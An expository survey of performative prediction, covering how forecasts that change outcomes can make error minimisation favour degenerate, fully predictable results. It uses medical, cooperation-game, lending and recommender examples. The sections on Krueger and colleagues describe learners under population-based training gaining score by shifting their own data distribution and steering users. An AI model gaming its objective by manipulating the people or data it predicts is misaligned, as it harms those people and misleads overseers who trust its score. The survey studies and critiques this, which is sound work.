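For an event with probability q, the variance is q(1 − q), so any response that changes the average also changes the spread, unless it replaces q with 1 − q. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out how far the optimum goes in this case. One of their examples is a company that forecasts how often its drug will cure a patient, where the placebo effect makes an optimistic forecast come partly true. If b is the cure rate without any forecast and p is the forecast, the actual rate is a weighted average of the two:

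q = αp + (1 − α)b,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the response.

Suppose b = 0.6 and α = 0.5. An accurate forecast of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24. The company's optimal forecast is 1, which means a certain cure. This forecast raises the actual cure rate to 0.8, so one patient in five is still not cured, but the expected squared error falls to 0.20.

Tsoy and colleagues prove that whenever α is at least one half, the optimal forecast is 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the baseline. A small difference between baselines near 50% can therefore have a large effect. With α = 0.5, if the drug would have cured 51% of patients, the optimal forecast is 100% and the actual rate is 75.5%. If it would have cured 49%, the optimal forecast is 0% and the actual rate is 24.5%. When the response is weaker (α below one half), the optimal forecast is 0% or 100% only if the baseline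 is far enough from 50%. With α = 0.4, the baseline must be above about 67% or below about 33%.

The drug model averages the response with the baseline, so even an extreme forecast can't raise the cure rate to 1 unless the baseline is already 1. The coin model added the response to the baseline, so a response strength of 0.8 and a baseline of 60% made the outcome certain and reduced the risk to zero. With the same numbers, the drug's cure rate rises to only 92%, and the risk is 0.08.

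These results assume that patients have already responded when the company measures its error. Tsoy and colleagues also consider forecasts that change too quickly for people to keep up, such as traffic forecasts, so that each forecast's error depends on the response to the previous one. If there is only one forecast, the accurate one is optimal, because people respond to it too late to affect its error. With two forecasts, exaggerating the first makes the second outcome easier to predict. For a baseline of 60%, α = 0.5 and a weight of 0.9 on the second error, the optimal first forecast is about 66%. This raises the actual rate to about 63%, which the second forecast matches exactly.

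### Responses that contradict the forecast

When people do the opposite of what a model predicts, reducing the uncertainty is harder. Tsoy and colleagues model this with a negative α. If α = −0.5 and the baseline is 60%, the optimal forecast is 52.5% and the actual probability is about 53.8%. The variance rises from 0.24 at the baseline to about 0.249, so even the best-scoring model leaves the event slightly harder to predict than before.

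A self-negating response can also make the outcome certain given the forecast, even though no forecast is ever correct. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses a version of the earlier threshold example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast θ is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise, so the outcome is always at least 0.5 away from the forecast.

Under a gradual response, the outcome is 1 with probability 1 − θ. The best forecast is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25, just as in the threshold example. But at that forecast the gradual response makes the outcome a coin flip, so the whole error is variance, whereas in the threshold example the whole error is squared gap. Because the performative risk is the same in both cases, a developer can't use it to tell whether the population's outcome has become certain.

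Past data might not help either. A developer who kept refitting the forecast to the average of all past outcomes would end up close to 0.5, because every forecast above 0.5 adds a 0 to the records and every other forecast adds a 1. About half of the recorded outcomes would be 1, as if they came from a fair coin, even though each forecast had determined its own outcome.

Real responses can have thresholds too, though less extreme ones. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Pupils just below it are more likely to graduate than those just above it.

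People in a sample may also respond differently from the wider population. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the two, for example between an app's existing users and all its potential users. In their worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population negates them. An app could then seem to have made its users predictable, but its developers would be wrong to expect new users to be predictable too.

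### When does the optimum move to an extreme?

In the drug example, the optimal forecast always becomes extreme once α reaches one half. Miller and colleagues have a theorem that helps to explain this threshold. It concerns when the performative risk is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards. A convex curve has no separate valleys, so any point that is lower than its surroundings is the lowest overall. The theorem has four conditions:

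- The loss is strongly convex in θ. For any fixed data, its curve bends upwards at least as sharply as γθ²/2, for some positive γ.
- The loss is smooth in the data. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss in θ by at most β.
- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. Changing θ by one unit moves the data by an average distance of at most ε.
- The map satisfies mixture dominance. Suppose that we score a fixed model on data from two different deployments and average the results. Its loss on data from deploying a model halfway between the two is no higher than this average, and the same holds for any other weighting.

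Under these conditions, the performative risk is convex whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), which means the loss curves upwards sharply enough to outweigh the effect of the moving data.

For the squared loss in the coin and drug examples, γ and β both equal 2, so the threshold is one half. In the coin model, the coefficient of θ² in the performative risk is 1 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is above one half, so the optimum was at an end of the allowed range when ε was 0.8.

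*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) shows that a weaker form of convexity can hold when the loss is not strongly convex for every data point. The result has a similar threshold but assumes that the performative optimum is also stable, which is often false.

Miller and colleagues show that their threshold can't be raised in general, using the example in which the only stable model is the worst one. The data are a point mass at εθ, and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Substituting z = εθ gives

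PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

If ε is below γ/(2β), the risk is lowest at θ = 0. Above that threshold, the risk falls as θ moves away from 0 in either direction, so the optimum is at the edge of the parameter set and depends entirely on where the developer sets the limits. With γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, for example, the lowest risk is −0.25 if θ can range from −1 to 1, and −25 if it can range from −10 to 10.

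The data at this optimum are a point mass, but the population hasn't collapsed. The data are a point mass for every θ, including θ = 0, so deployment removes no spread. The risk falls because this particular loss is lower when θz is large, not because the data become easier to predict.

Collapse can also occur when the performative risk is convex. In the price example, the coefficient of θ² is σ² + (1 − a)², which is positive for every a, so the risk is convex. When a = 1, the only forecast that minimises it makes every firm raise its prices by the same amount.

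## Why can the best-scoring solution be a bad one?

Nothing so far shows that a collapse is bad. People often value predictability for its own sake, and a population whose outcomes became certain might be better off. Several arguments have been made against degenerate optima, and some prove more than others.

### Certain recovery and certain death have the same score

The variance of the outcome is zero whether everyone recovers or everyone dies, and a model that correctly predicts either outcome has a perfect score.

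In the drug example from Tsoy and colleagues, a tiny difference in error can determine whether most patients are cured. With a response strength of 0.5 and a baseline cure rate of 49%, the optimal forecast is 0, which has a performative risk of 0.245 and cuts the cure rate to 24.5%. A forecast of 1 has a risk of 0.255 and raises the cure rate to 74.5%. By choosing the lower risk, the company gives up 50 cures per hundred patients to improve its score by 0.01.

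When few patients survive, the nearest fully predictable outcome is that all of them die. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that helps doctors allocate ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients no longer get it, and they die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, its forecast for the group falls to 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't see this in its records, because none of them receive it.

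Under squared loss, the expected error on this group falls from 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.08, to zero. If a better treatment instead raised survival to 50%, even a perfect forecast would have an expected error of 0.25. The loss treats certain death and certain survival alike, but it penalises any treatment that raises survival from 9% to less than 91%, because these patients' outcomes become harder to predict.

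### Accurate models that harm patients

The ECMO example involves retraining, but van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a single deployment can harm patients while accuracy improves. They measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

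In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. The hospital then treats only the patients with better forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

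In a hypothetical example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these survive with or without treatment. Of the others, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. The model's forecasts are 0.6 and 0.4, which were accurate when everyone was treated. After deployment, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, so ten more patients in every hundred die. Both measures of accuracy still improve. The AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. The expected squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.22, and retraining lowers it to 0.20.

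The theorem behind the example covers a simple setting with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and a single yes-or-no feature that splits patients into two groups. Before deployment, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group whose forecast is above a threshold, and the share of patients in each group stays the same. If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC can't fall. Deployment is harmful if doctors withdraw the treatment from a group that it helped, or start giving it to a group that it hurts. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on the old data.

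Because only one group's treatment changes, the direction of the AUC reveals whether that group gained or lost, provided we also know what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the cases:

| Predicted outcome | Treated before deployment | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Desirable, such as survival | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
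| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In the simulations, harmful deployments occur without extreme treatment effects, and some raise the AUC by more than 0.1. The simulations use no patient records, so they don't measure how often this happens in hospitals. Doctors do something similar to the example in small cell lung cancer, where they use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome. The theorem doesn't yet extend to continuous features, or to hospitals where treatment already varied from patient to patient.

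A calibration check can show that outcomes have changed, but not whether they have got worse. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a forecast of 40%, about 40% have the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, only 20% of those patients now survive, so the model would fail the check, but it would also fail if survival had improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, the treatment is unchanged or has no effect. A model that passes both before and after deployment has therefore made no difference to patients' outcomes. If the model were retrained, it would pass despite the harm, because its new forecast of 20% would be correct. The researchers recommend randomised trials that give the model to some doctors and not to others, then compare their patients' outcomes.

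A helpful model can also look bad. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent many of the predicted episodes, so the model seems to exaggerate the risk. If the true risk was 80%, as forecast, and treatment lowers it to 50%, the forecast's expected squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.34. A hospital that judged the model by its error might withdraw it.

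### Several accurate forecasts, with different consequences

The medical examples compare a population before and after deployment. When people's choices depend on one another, two forecasts can both be exactly right yet leave people in very different situations. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study this with a game about collective risk.

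Each person is a point in a network and belongs to a group with their neighbours. Everyone starts with the same endowment and can give up part of it to cooperate, which might stand for getting vaccinated or cutting emissions. If enough people in the group cooperate, the group avoids a disaster. Otherwise, everyone in it risks losing their endowment. In the simulations, the endowment is 1, cooperators give up 0.2, and a group with too few cooperators has a 40% chance of disaster. Someone who doesn't cooperate therefore has an expected payoff of 1 if the group succeeds and 0.6 if it fails. A cooperator's expected payoff is 0.2 lower in each case.

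Cooperating is worthwhile only if the group is exactly one cooperator short. People can't see one another's choices in advance, but a predictor publishes a forecast for each person, and those who trust it respond to its forecasts for their neighbours. The table shows the possible results for three people who are all connected, fully trust the forecast and need two cooperators.

| Forecast | What people do | Correct forecasts | Total expected payoff |
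|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperate | The same two cooperate | 3 of 3 | 2.6 |
| Nobody cooperates | Nobody cooperates | 3 of 3 | 1.8 |
| One cooperates | The other two cooperate | 0 of 3 | 2.6 |
| All three cooperate | Nobody cooperates | 0 of 3 | 1.8 |

The forecast in the top row is no more accurate than the one below it, but it leaves everyone better off. The forecast in the third row is completely wrong, yet it does as much good as the best accurate one.

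In other networks, no accurate forecast brings success. Suppose the three people stand in a line, and each group needs two thirds of its members to cooperate. The groups at the ends have two members each, and both must cooperate. Full success therefore requires all three people to cooperate. But if the middle person expects both neighbours to cooperate, they stop cooperating because their own group already has enough cooperators. The only accurate forecast is that nobody cooperates. To get everyone to cooperate, the predictor has to falsely tell the middle person that one neighbour won't.

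Góis and colleagues also prove that retraining usually leads to no cooperation when everyone is connected and trusts the forecast. A retrained predictor forecasts that people will repeat what they just did. Suppose there are 100 people, 50 must cooperate, and the first forecast is equally likely to contain any number of cooperators from 0 to 100. If it contains exactly 50, each of them believes their contribution is essential, so the same 50 keep cooperating. If it contains 49, the other 51 each think their contribution would reach the threshold, so they cooperate while the original 49 stop. The next forecast therefore contains 51 cooperators, nobody feels needed, and cooperation ends. With any other starting number, nobody cooperates after the first forecast. Cooperation is therefore absent in the end in 100 cases out of 101, and the forecasts are then perfectly accurate. With 10 people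 and a threshold of 5, this happens in 10 cases out of 11.

In the full model, people can lose trust in the predictor. Each person compares the forecast with their own expectation of what neighbours will do, and updates their trust by Bayes' rule. If someone's trust is 0.5 and they expect a neighbour to cooperate with probability 0.8, a correct forecast that the neighbour won't cooperate raises their trust to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.83. For the three people in a line, a predictor that maximises accuracy forecasts universal failure for ever, and trust in it approaches 100%. A predictor that maximises success has to use up trust to get everyone to cooperate. In some settings, its best policy is then to forecast failure correctly for a round, because trust recovers fastest when a forecast is both unexpected and correct.

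For larger networks of people, Góis and colleagues trained neural networks as predictors over games of 20 rounds. In networks of 20 people, predictors trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless the threshold was as low as 20% or 30%. Predictors trained for welfare produced more successful groups but less accurate forecasts. With a threshold of 50%, training for both goals at once produced a Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy nor group success can improve without the other getting worse. A predictor that did not account for its effect on trust could raise cooperation only to about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, before cooperation fell back to about 0.1.

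The ratio of total welfare in the best state to that in the worst equilibrium is a rough measure of what is at stake. For a fully connected population, it is about (1 − cT)/(1 − r), where c is the cost of cooperating, T the threshold and r the chance of disaster. With c = 0.2, T = 0.5 and r = 0.4, total welfare is about 1.5 times as high in the best state as in the worst equilibrium.

The game supports only part of the case against degenerate optima. It shows that accuracy doesn't distinguish good predictable outcomes from bad ones, but it doesn't show that minimising error makes outcomes predictable. In the game, the forecasts and people's trust fully determine what people choose, so there is no variance for a predictor to remove. The results also hardly changed when the researchers let the predictors trained for accuracy account for people's reactions.

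It is also relevant to a dispute about how to judge predictions that affect people. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, summarise two positions from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the appraisal view, a prediction's effects can count in its favour. On the mitigation view, modellers should anticipate those effects and correct for them. Khosrowi is satisfied with neither, because appraisal lets moral values undermine a model's credibility, while mitigation may give up real benefits. In the game, mitigation usually leads to universal failure. Góis and colleagues don't think it's ethical to publish a forecast known to be wrong. But when several forecasts would come true, the choice between them also determines how people fare.

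### What a low error stops measuring

Another objection applies even if nobody is worse off. After a collapse, a model might have learned very little about the people it predicts, even though we usually take a low error as evidence that it has learned something about them.

In the coin model with the stronger response, the optimum predicts 1 at X = 1 and has a performative risk of zero. But the true probability at X = 1 is 0.6 at baseline, so this solution has an expected squared error of 0.4 on baseline data, compared with 0.25 for predicting 0.5 in every case.

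A developer can fairly argue that the baseline population no longer exists and that a model should fit the world it works in, as long as the model keeps its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that if a competitor enters the market for traffic predictions, each service affects fewer drivers, and the best prediction can change a lot. If the response strength in the coin model fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the model that had zero error would have an error of 0.25, no better than the even bet.

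Population collapse also removes the evidence needed to correct mistakes. Fybish and Susnjak describe feedback loops in which a group supplies less and less of the training data, and in extreme cases disappears from it. Similarly, a lender's later records may contain only the loans it approved. If it wrongly turned away people with erratic incomes, it can't discover the mistake from those records.

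This argument shows that we can't use the model's score on a collapsed population to judge how well it would predict anyone else, but it doesn't show that the population is worse off.

### People whose losses the score leaves out

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that accuracy is not a neutral goal. Economists often measure social welfare as a weighted average of how well off people are:

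Welfare = E[w(x) u(x, y)],

where u is a person's benefit and w is the weight that a planner gives to people with features x. Maximising accuracy amounts to setting u to 1 if the prediction about a person is correct and 0 if it is wrong, with the same weight for everyone. That might suit film recommendations, but a patient gains nothing from a correct forecast of their own death.

When the model changes who is in the data, it also changes the weights, and anyone who leaves has a weight of zero. Some people were never in the data. In the earlier price example, every firm raised its prices by exactly the forecast amount, but the data didn't include the customers who paid those higher prices.

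The weight given to each group also matters when everyone stays. In the loan version of the stronger coin model, after the collapse, the group with better prospects always repays and the other always defaults, but half of all borrowers still repay, as before. If we count repayment as the benefit, welfare is unchanged when we weight everyone equally and falls when we give the worse-off group any extra weight.

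Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a default impoverishes the borrower as well as costing the lender money, and that supervised learning typically ignores the borrower's loss. They also cite a result about people who change their features to get a better decision. Under the standard assumption that everyone responds rationally, the optimal decision rules maximise social burden, which is roughly the effort or money that deserving applicants must spend to be accepted.

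These examples show that a low error can come with large losses, not that it always does. If the erratic viewers who leave a video platform find another they like better, the first platform's error has fallen without anyone losing much.

### How much depends on power over the population

Only a firm that can change its population can gain from a collapse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a bound on the gain from steering in terms of the firm's performative power, P, the largest average change that it can cause in people's data. Let θ* be the model that best fits the current data and θ_PO the performative optimum. Under suitable regularity conditions,

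PR(θ*) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ ξP,

where ξ depends on how quickly the loss changes as the data move. On the current data, θ* is at least as good as the optimum. The optimum can therefore do better only because the data move, and P limits how far they can. The bound is only a ceiling, so a powerful firm may still gain very little.

A company can therefore achieve a lower error through greater influence rather than better knowledge. In the drug example with a baseline of 60%, a company whose forecasts have no effect on patients can't get its error below 0.24, while companies with response strengths of 0.5 and 0.8 can reach 0.20 and 0.08. A regulator who ranked the three by error after deployment would favour the most influential one, though all three know the same amount about the drug.

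Power is not wrong in itself, since we want hospitals to have a large effect on whether patients survive. But people subject to a powerful predictor may be unable to avoid its effects. In the economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, outside options reduce performative power, and two firms whose services are perfect substitutes have none. Competition helps less against population collapse, because a rival platform gives the erratic viewers somewhere to go, and their departure lowers the first platform's error.

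### Putting the wanted outcome into the loss

Most of these objections apply to a loss that measures only accuracy. A loss can also reward desired outcomes, like the one in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that rewards only y = 1. The best model under a loss that favours accurate forecasts may be completely different from the best model under one that favours more graduates. On this view, the mistake is the choice of loss, not minimising performative risk as such. In the drug example, adding a penalty of just over 0.02 for each uncured patient would move the optimal forecast from 0 to 1.

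Kim and Perdomo want to let developers compare such goals without training a new model for each. They study outcome performativity, where a decision about a person can change that person's outcome but not their features or who is in the population. The probability of a good outcome is p*(x, ŷ), where x is the person's features and ŷ is one of a finite list of decisions. A developer who knew p* could find the best decision for anyone, under any loss, by trying each ŷ in turn, but p* may be too complicated to learn.

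Kim and Perdomo therefore look for a simpler substitute, which they call a performative omnipredictor. The developer first chooses a collection of losses and a class of decision rules to compete against. For every loss in the collection, choosing decisions as if the substitute were true must give an expected loss within a small margin ε of that of the best rule in the class. They prove that an omnipredictor always exists for bounded losses. Its size depends on the complexity of the losses and rules, the number of decisions and ε, but not on the complexity of p*.

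In one example, x and the decision ŷ are each +1 or −1, and the probability of a good outcome is 1/2 + βxŷ. If β = 0.3, a decision that matches x makes a good outcome 80% likely, and the opposite decision makes it 20% likely. The outcome's variance is 0.16 either way. Minimising a loss that counts bad outcomes leads to matching decisions, while minimising one that counts good outcomes leads to opposite decisions, and the omnipredictor must find the right rule for both. An ordinary logistic regression with separate terms for x and ŷ fails because, when the decisions are random, neither x nor ŷ alone is correlated with the outcome, so the regression predicts 1/2 for everyone.

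To train an omnipredictor, developers need data from an experiment that assigned decisions at random. The algorithm compares the loss the substitute predicts for each rule with that rule's loss in the experiment, and corrects the substitute wherever the two disagree. It also checks the rules that the substitute recommends. The number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/ε².

The guarantee doesn't determine which loss to choose, so a developer who optimises for accuracy alone can still end up with a solution that makes failure certain. It also doesn't cover population collapse, because it assumes that decisions don't affect who is in the data. The experiment may be hard to justify, because a school would have to decide at random which pupils to treat as likely to drop out.

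### When certainty is good

Suppose a school helps every pupil at risk of dropping out, and all its pupils graduate. The outcome no longer varies, so a model that predicts graduation for everyone is always right. This fits the definition of a degenerate optimum, even though removing the uncertainty was good for the pupils.

How the school reaches a graduation rate of 100% still matters, because it could also do so by making the exams trivial or by pushing weaker pupils out before their final year. The records of its final-year pupils might look the same in all three cases. Rosenfeld and Xu discuss a school that uses a model to decide who gets help with an exit exam. The model's accuracy doesn't show how much each pupil benefits from passing, or whether those selected want to take part.

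A collision warning that prevents every crash is an even clearer case where certainty is good, but minimising error might not lead to it. Suppose a car warns its driver whenever it forecasts at least a 70% chance of a crash. The true chance is 90% without a warning and zero with one. A warning requires a forecast of at least 0.7, and since no crash follows, the squared error is at least 0.49. If the system forecasts 0.69 and gives no warning, nine in ten drivers crash, but the expected squared error is lower, at about 0.13.

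The problem arises because one number serves as both the forecast and the warning. If developers separate them, they can score a forecast of what will happen after the driver is warned. When the warning prevents every crash, the correct forecast is zero, and that forecast gets a perfect score.

So low variance alone doesn't make an optimum bad. Somebody must also be worse off, by some standard other than predictive error, than they would have been at baseline or under another available model. That includes people who have left the data or were never in it. If another model would have been equally accurate and better for them, as in the three-person game, accuracy doesn't justify choosing the worse one. If the better model is less accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for their benefit.

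The objection about evidence applies whenever someone treats a low error as proof that the model could predict outcomes in the original population, even if nobody was harmed. The school where everyone graduates may have only helped its pupils, but its perfect record doesn't show that its model could have identified those who would have failed without help.

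## Do learning algorithms actually find such solutions?

A degenerate optimum can exist without any training method reaching it. Most methods fit a model to data that developers have already collected, and choosing a different θ can't change those data. In the first version of the coin model, retraining stops at the stable point, although a slightly bolder forecast would have a lower performative risk. The developer could find this out only by deploying a different model or by knowing how the coin responds to forecasts.

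Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish whether such an incentive exists from how it affects a learner. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

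A weak learner may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive. For example, a news recommender might gain by driving away unpredictable readers but lack the data to predict which articles would do it. Krueger and colleagues therefore tested learners on problems so simple that any revealed incentive should show up in the learners' behaviour.

### Getting one number wrong to make another predictable

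In the first test, the learner has no features and predicts two numbers at each step. Both numbers come from normal distributions with mean 0, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the variance of the first drops to zero at the next step.

Suppose both variances are otherwise 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has a total expected squared error of 2. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has a total of about 1.25, because it adds about 0.25 to the error on the second number and removes all the error on the first. This second learner fails the test because it lowered its error by changing the data.

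Plain gradient descent passed the test. The variance of the first number depends on the previous prediction of the second, so raising the current prediction of the second does not reduce the current loss. The gradient only moves that prediction back towards 0.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it scores them, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. If a learner's second prediction rises above 0.5 by chance, its error on the first number vanishes, and the method is more likely to copy that learner. Larger populations are more likely to contain such a learner, and shorter intervals give the method more chances to copy it. With large populations, learners trained this way often failed the test, although the loss function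 had not changed.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains the learner half a point immediately but loses it a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Ordinary training produced defection, but population-based training often produced cooperation.

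One explanation is that population-based training compares learners over a longer period than a single move. But learners also cooperated when the method compared them after every move, so Krueger and colleagues suggest a second explanation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. To check this, they tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, without population-based training. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only when they started it from a specially chosen state and memory.

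The same correlation exists in performative prediction, since a model's score after deployment depends on data the model helped to produce. Any procedure that scores each model on its own induced data and keeps the best will favour steering the data as well as predicting it accurately, even without a model of the population or planning ahead. A company does this when it tries two models on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the lower error, provided the users have had time to respond.

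### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article they will click, and the site uses the prediction to choose the top article. The loyalty of that user type then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article always rises. More loyal types visit more often.

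After a few hundred steps, the users typically all belonged to one type. This population collapse isn't evidence that the learner was optimising for it. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the environment to shift. A user type that visits often and likes what it sees becomes more loyal and visits even more, whatever method trains the network.

In the experiment, when population-based training compared 20 learners every ten steps, accuracy rose sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. These results held across other settings as long as the mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than their interests did.

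When Krueger and colleagues compared learners with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. They take this as a sign that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. That may be right, but accuracy and shift are hard to separate, because a site's users are easier to predict when they are all of one type. Some learners may have passed 60% because their users had already changed.

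### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy for incentives that population-based training reveals. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and after every step each moves to a different copy. In the two-number test, a learner that predicts more than 0.5 for the second number still removes the variance of the first number, but another learner benefits. The learner that made the prediction gains no advantage over the others, so population-based training is no more likely to copy it.

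This worked in both simple tests, where it cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was the prisoner's dilemma with only ten learners and a comparison after every move, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news recommender, context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the shift under population-based training, and without it, context swapping mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues point out that the copies start with the same users but come to differ, so a good prediction in one copy may be a bad one in another. Context swapping removes a learner's reward for changing its users, but the users still change in response to what they are shown, and in this environment that was enough to produce a single type.

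### Methods that minimise performative risk directly

Unlike context swapping, some methods deliberately include the effect of deployment in what the algorithm minimises. These methods are the most obvious candidates for finding a degenerate optimum, because they reduce risk by steering the data as well as by learning from it.

Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, published one such method in November 2026. It uses the same split of performative risk into learning and steering as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, and each round has three steps:

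1. Deploy the current model, collect data, and use them to calculate the loss of nearby models. This gives the learning term.
2. Change each parameter slightly, one at a time, and deploy each altered model. The loss of the current model on the resulting data shows how the population's response affects the risk.
3. Combine the two estimates to choose a new model within a limited distance of the current one, and deploy it. If the risk falls by roughly as much as predicted, keep the new model. Otherwise go back to the old one and search closer to it next time.

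For a model with 100 parameters, the method needs samples from 102 deployments per round: the current model, 100 altered versions and the trial model. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these deployments may affect people even when the method rejects the trial model.

The coin model with the stronger response shows how a method of this kind could reach a collapse. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.8, the slope of the performative risk is −0.2 − 1.2θ. If a developer starts from the best fit to baseline data, θ = 0.1, the risk falls as θ increases to 1/2, where every outcome is certain. But if they start from θ = −0.2, the risk falls as θ decreases, so a method that only moves downhill misses the degenerate optimum and ends at θ = −1/2. There, the model predicts 0 at X = 1, the true probability is 0.2, and the risk is 0.2.

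Du and colleagues guarantee only that, with high probability, their method gets close to a point where the slope is zero. They also measure success in their experiments by the size of the slope, which can't reveal a collapse. In the coin example, the slope is zero only at the worst model. At the collapsed optimum it is −0.8, because the risk is still falling when θ reaches its limit.

Their main experiments use real credit and income records with simulated responses. When everyone responds in the same linear way, methods that assume a linear response get closer to a zero slope than the new method does with the same number of samples. When two groups respond in opposite directions, the new method does best. In these experiments the population's response accounts for nearly all of the slope, so the new method is mostly following the gain from steering the population.

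The opposite responses could even allow a conditional collapse. The two groups have different true outcomes, such as defaulting or not defaulting, so a classifier that moved their features apart would have an easier task, even with the random noise in the simulated responses. Du and colleagues report the slope and the number of samples, but not how far apart the groups moved or how spread out the data became.

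The feedback a method uses also determines which kinds of steering it can find. Miller and colleagues proposed a two-stage method that deploys random models, fits a linear shift to the results, and then minimises the predicted risk. Because a shift leaves the spread of the data unchanged, their method can't predict that a model will make outcomes less noisy. Other methods that Du and colleagues tested make no assumption about how the data respond to the model. They measure the loss of slightly altered models, each on the data it produces. Less noise lowers that loss, so these methods could move towards a collapse.

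Cyffers and colleagues estimate the response from successive deployments and add its effect to the ordinary gradient. They prove that the performative risk is convex when the response makes two classes harder to tell apart, however strong the response is. In that case the optimal model has limited influence on the data, and their bound on the size of its parameters shrinks as the response gets stronger. If the response makes the classes easier to separate, which could lead to collapse, the risk can stop being convex and the guarantee no longer applies. In experiments on simulated data and house prices, they report accuracy, the path of the parameters and the error in the estimated response, but not the spread of the induced data.

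### Have real systems narrowed their users?

There is little direct evidence that learning algorithms find such solutions. A direct test would train a system to minimise its error after deployment, then check whether its users' outcomes had become less varied than under a reference model. None of the recent experiments on recommenders and generative models described here runs this test, though several measure some kind of narrowing.

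The clearest example of collapse is a mathematical model in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026). In it, a generative model offers users several outputs at a time, and developers train the next version only on the outputs users pick. Suppose the generative model produces two kinds of picture, A and B, equally often, and each user sees two pictures at random. When the pictures are of different kinds, the user picks A 60% of the time. A then makes up 55% of the picks, so the next version produces it 55% of the time. If this continues, A's share reaches 89% after ten rounds and about 99% after twenty.

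In the limit, the model produces only A, users can pick only A, and the logarithmic loss on their picks is zero. This is a full collapse and a performative optimum, even though training never compared models on the data they produced. Each version only copied what users had picked from the previous version's outputs, so hiding the incentive to steer would not have prevented the collapse.

Wei and colleagues also model users whose tastes drift towards what they see. They prove that almost any output can then take over if it starts with a large enough share, users already lean towards it, and no other output has the same features. Mixing in enough data from outside the loop prevents this. Their experiments with small image and text models agree with the theory, but the setting is extreme, because developers rarely train only on a model's own outputs.

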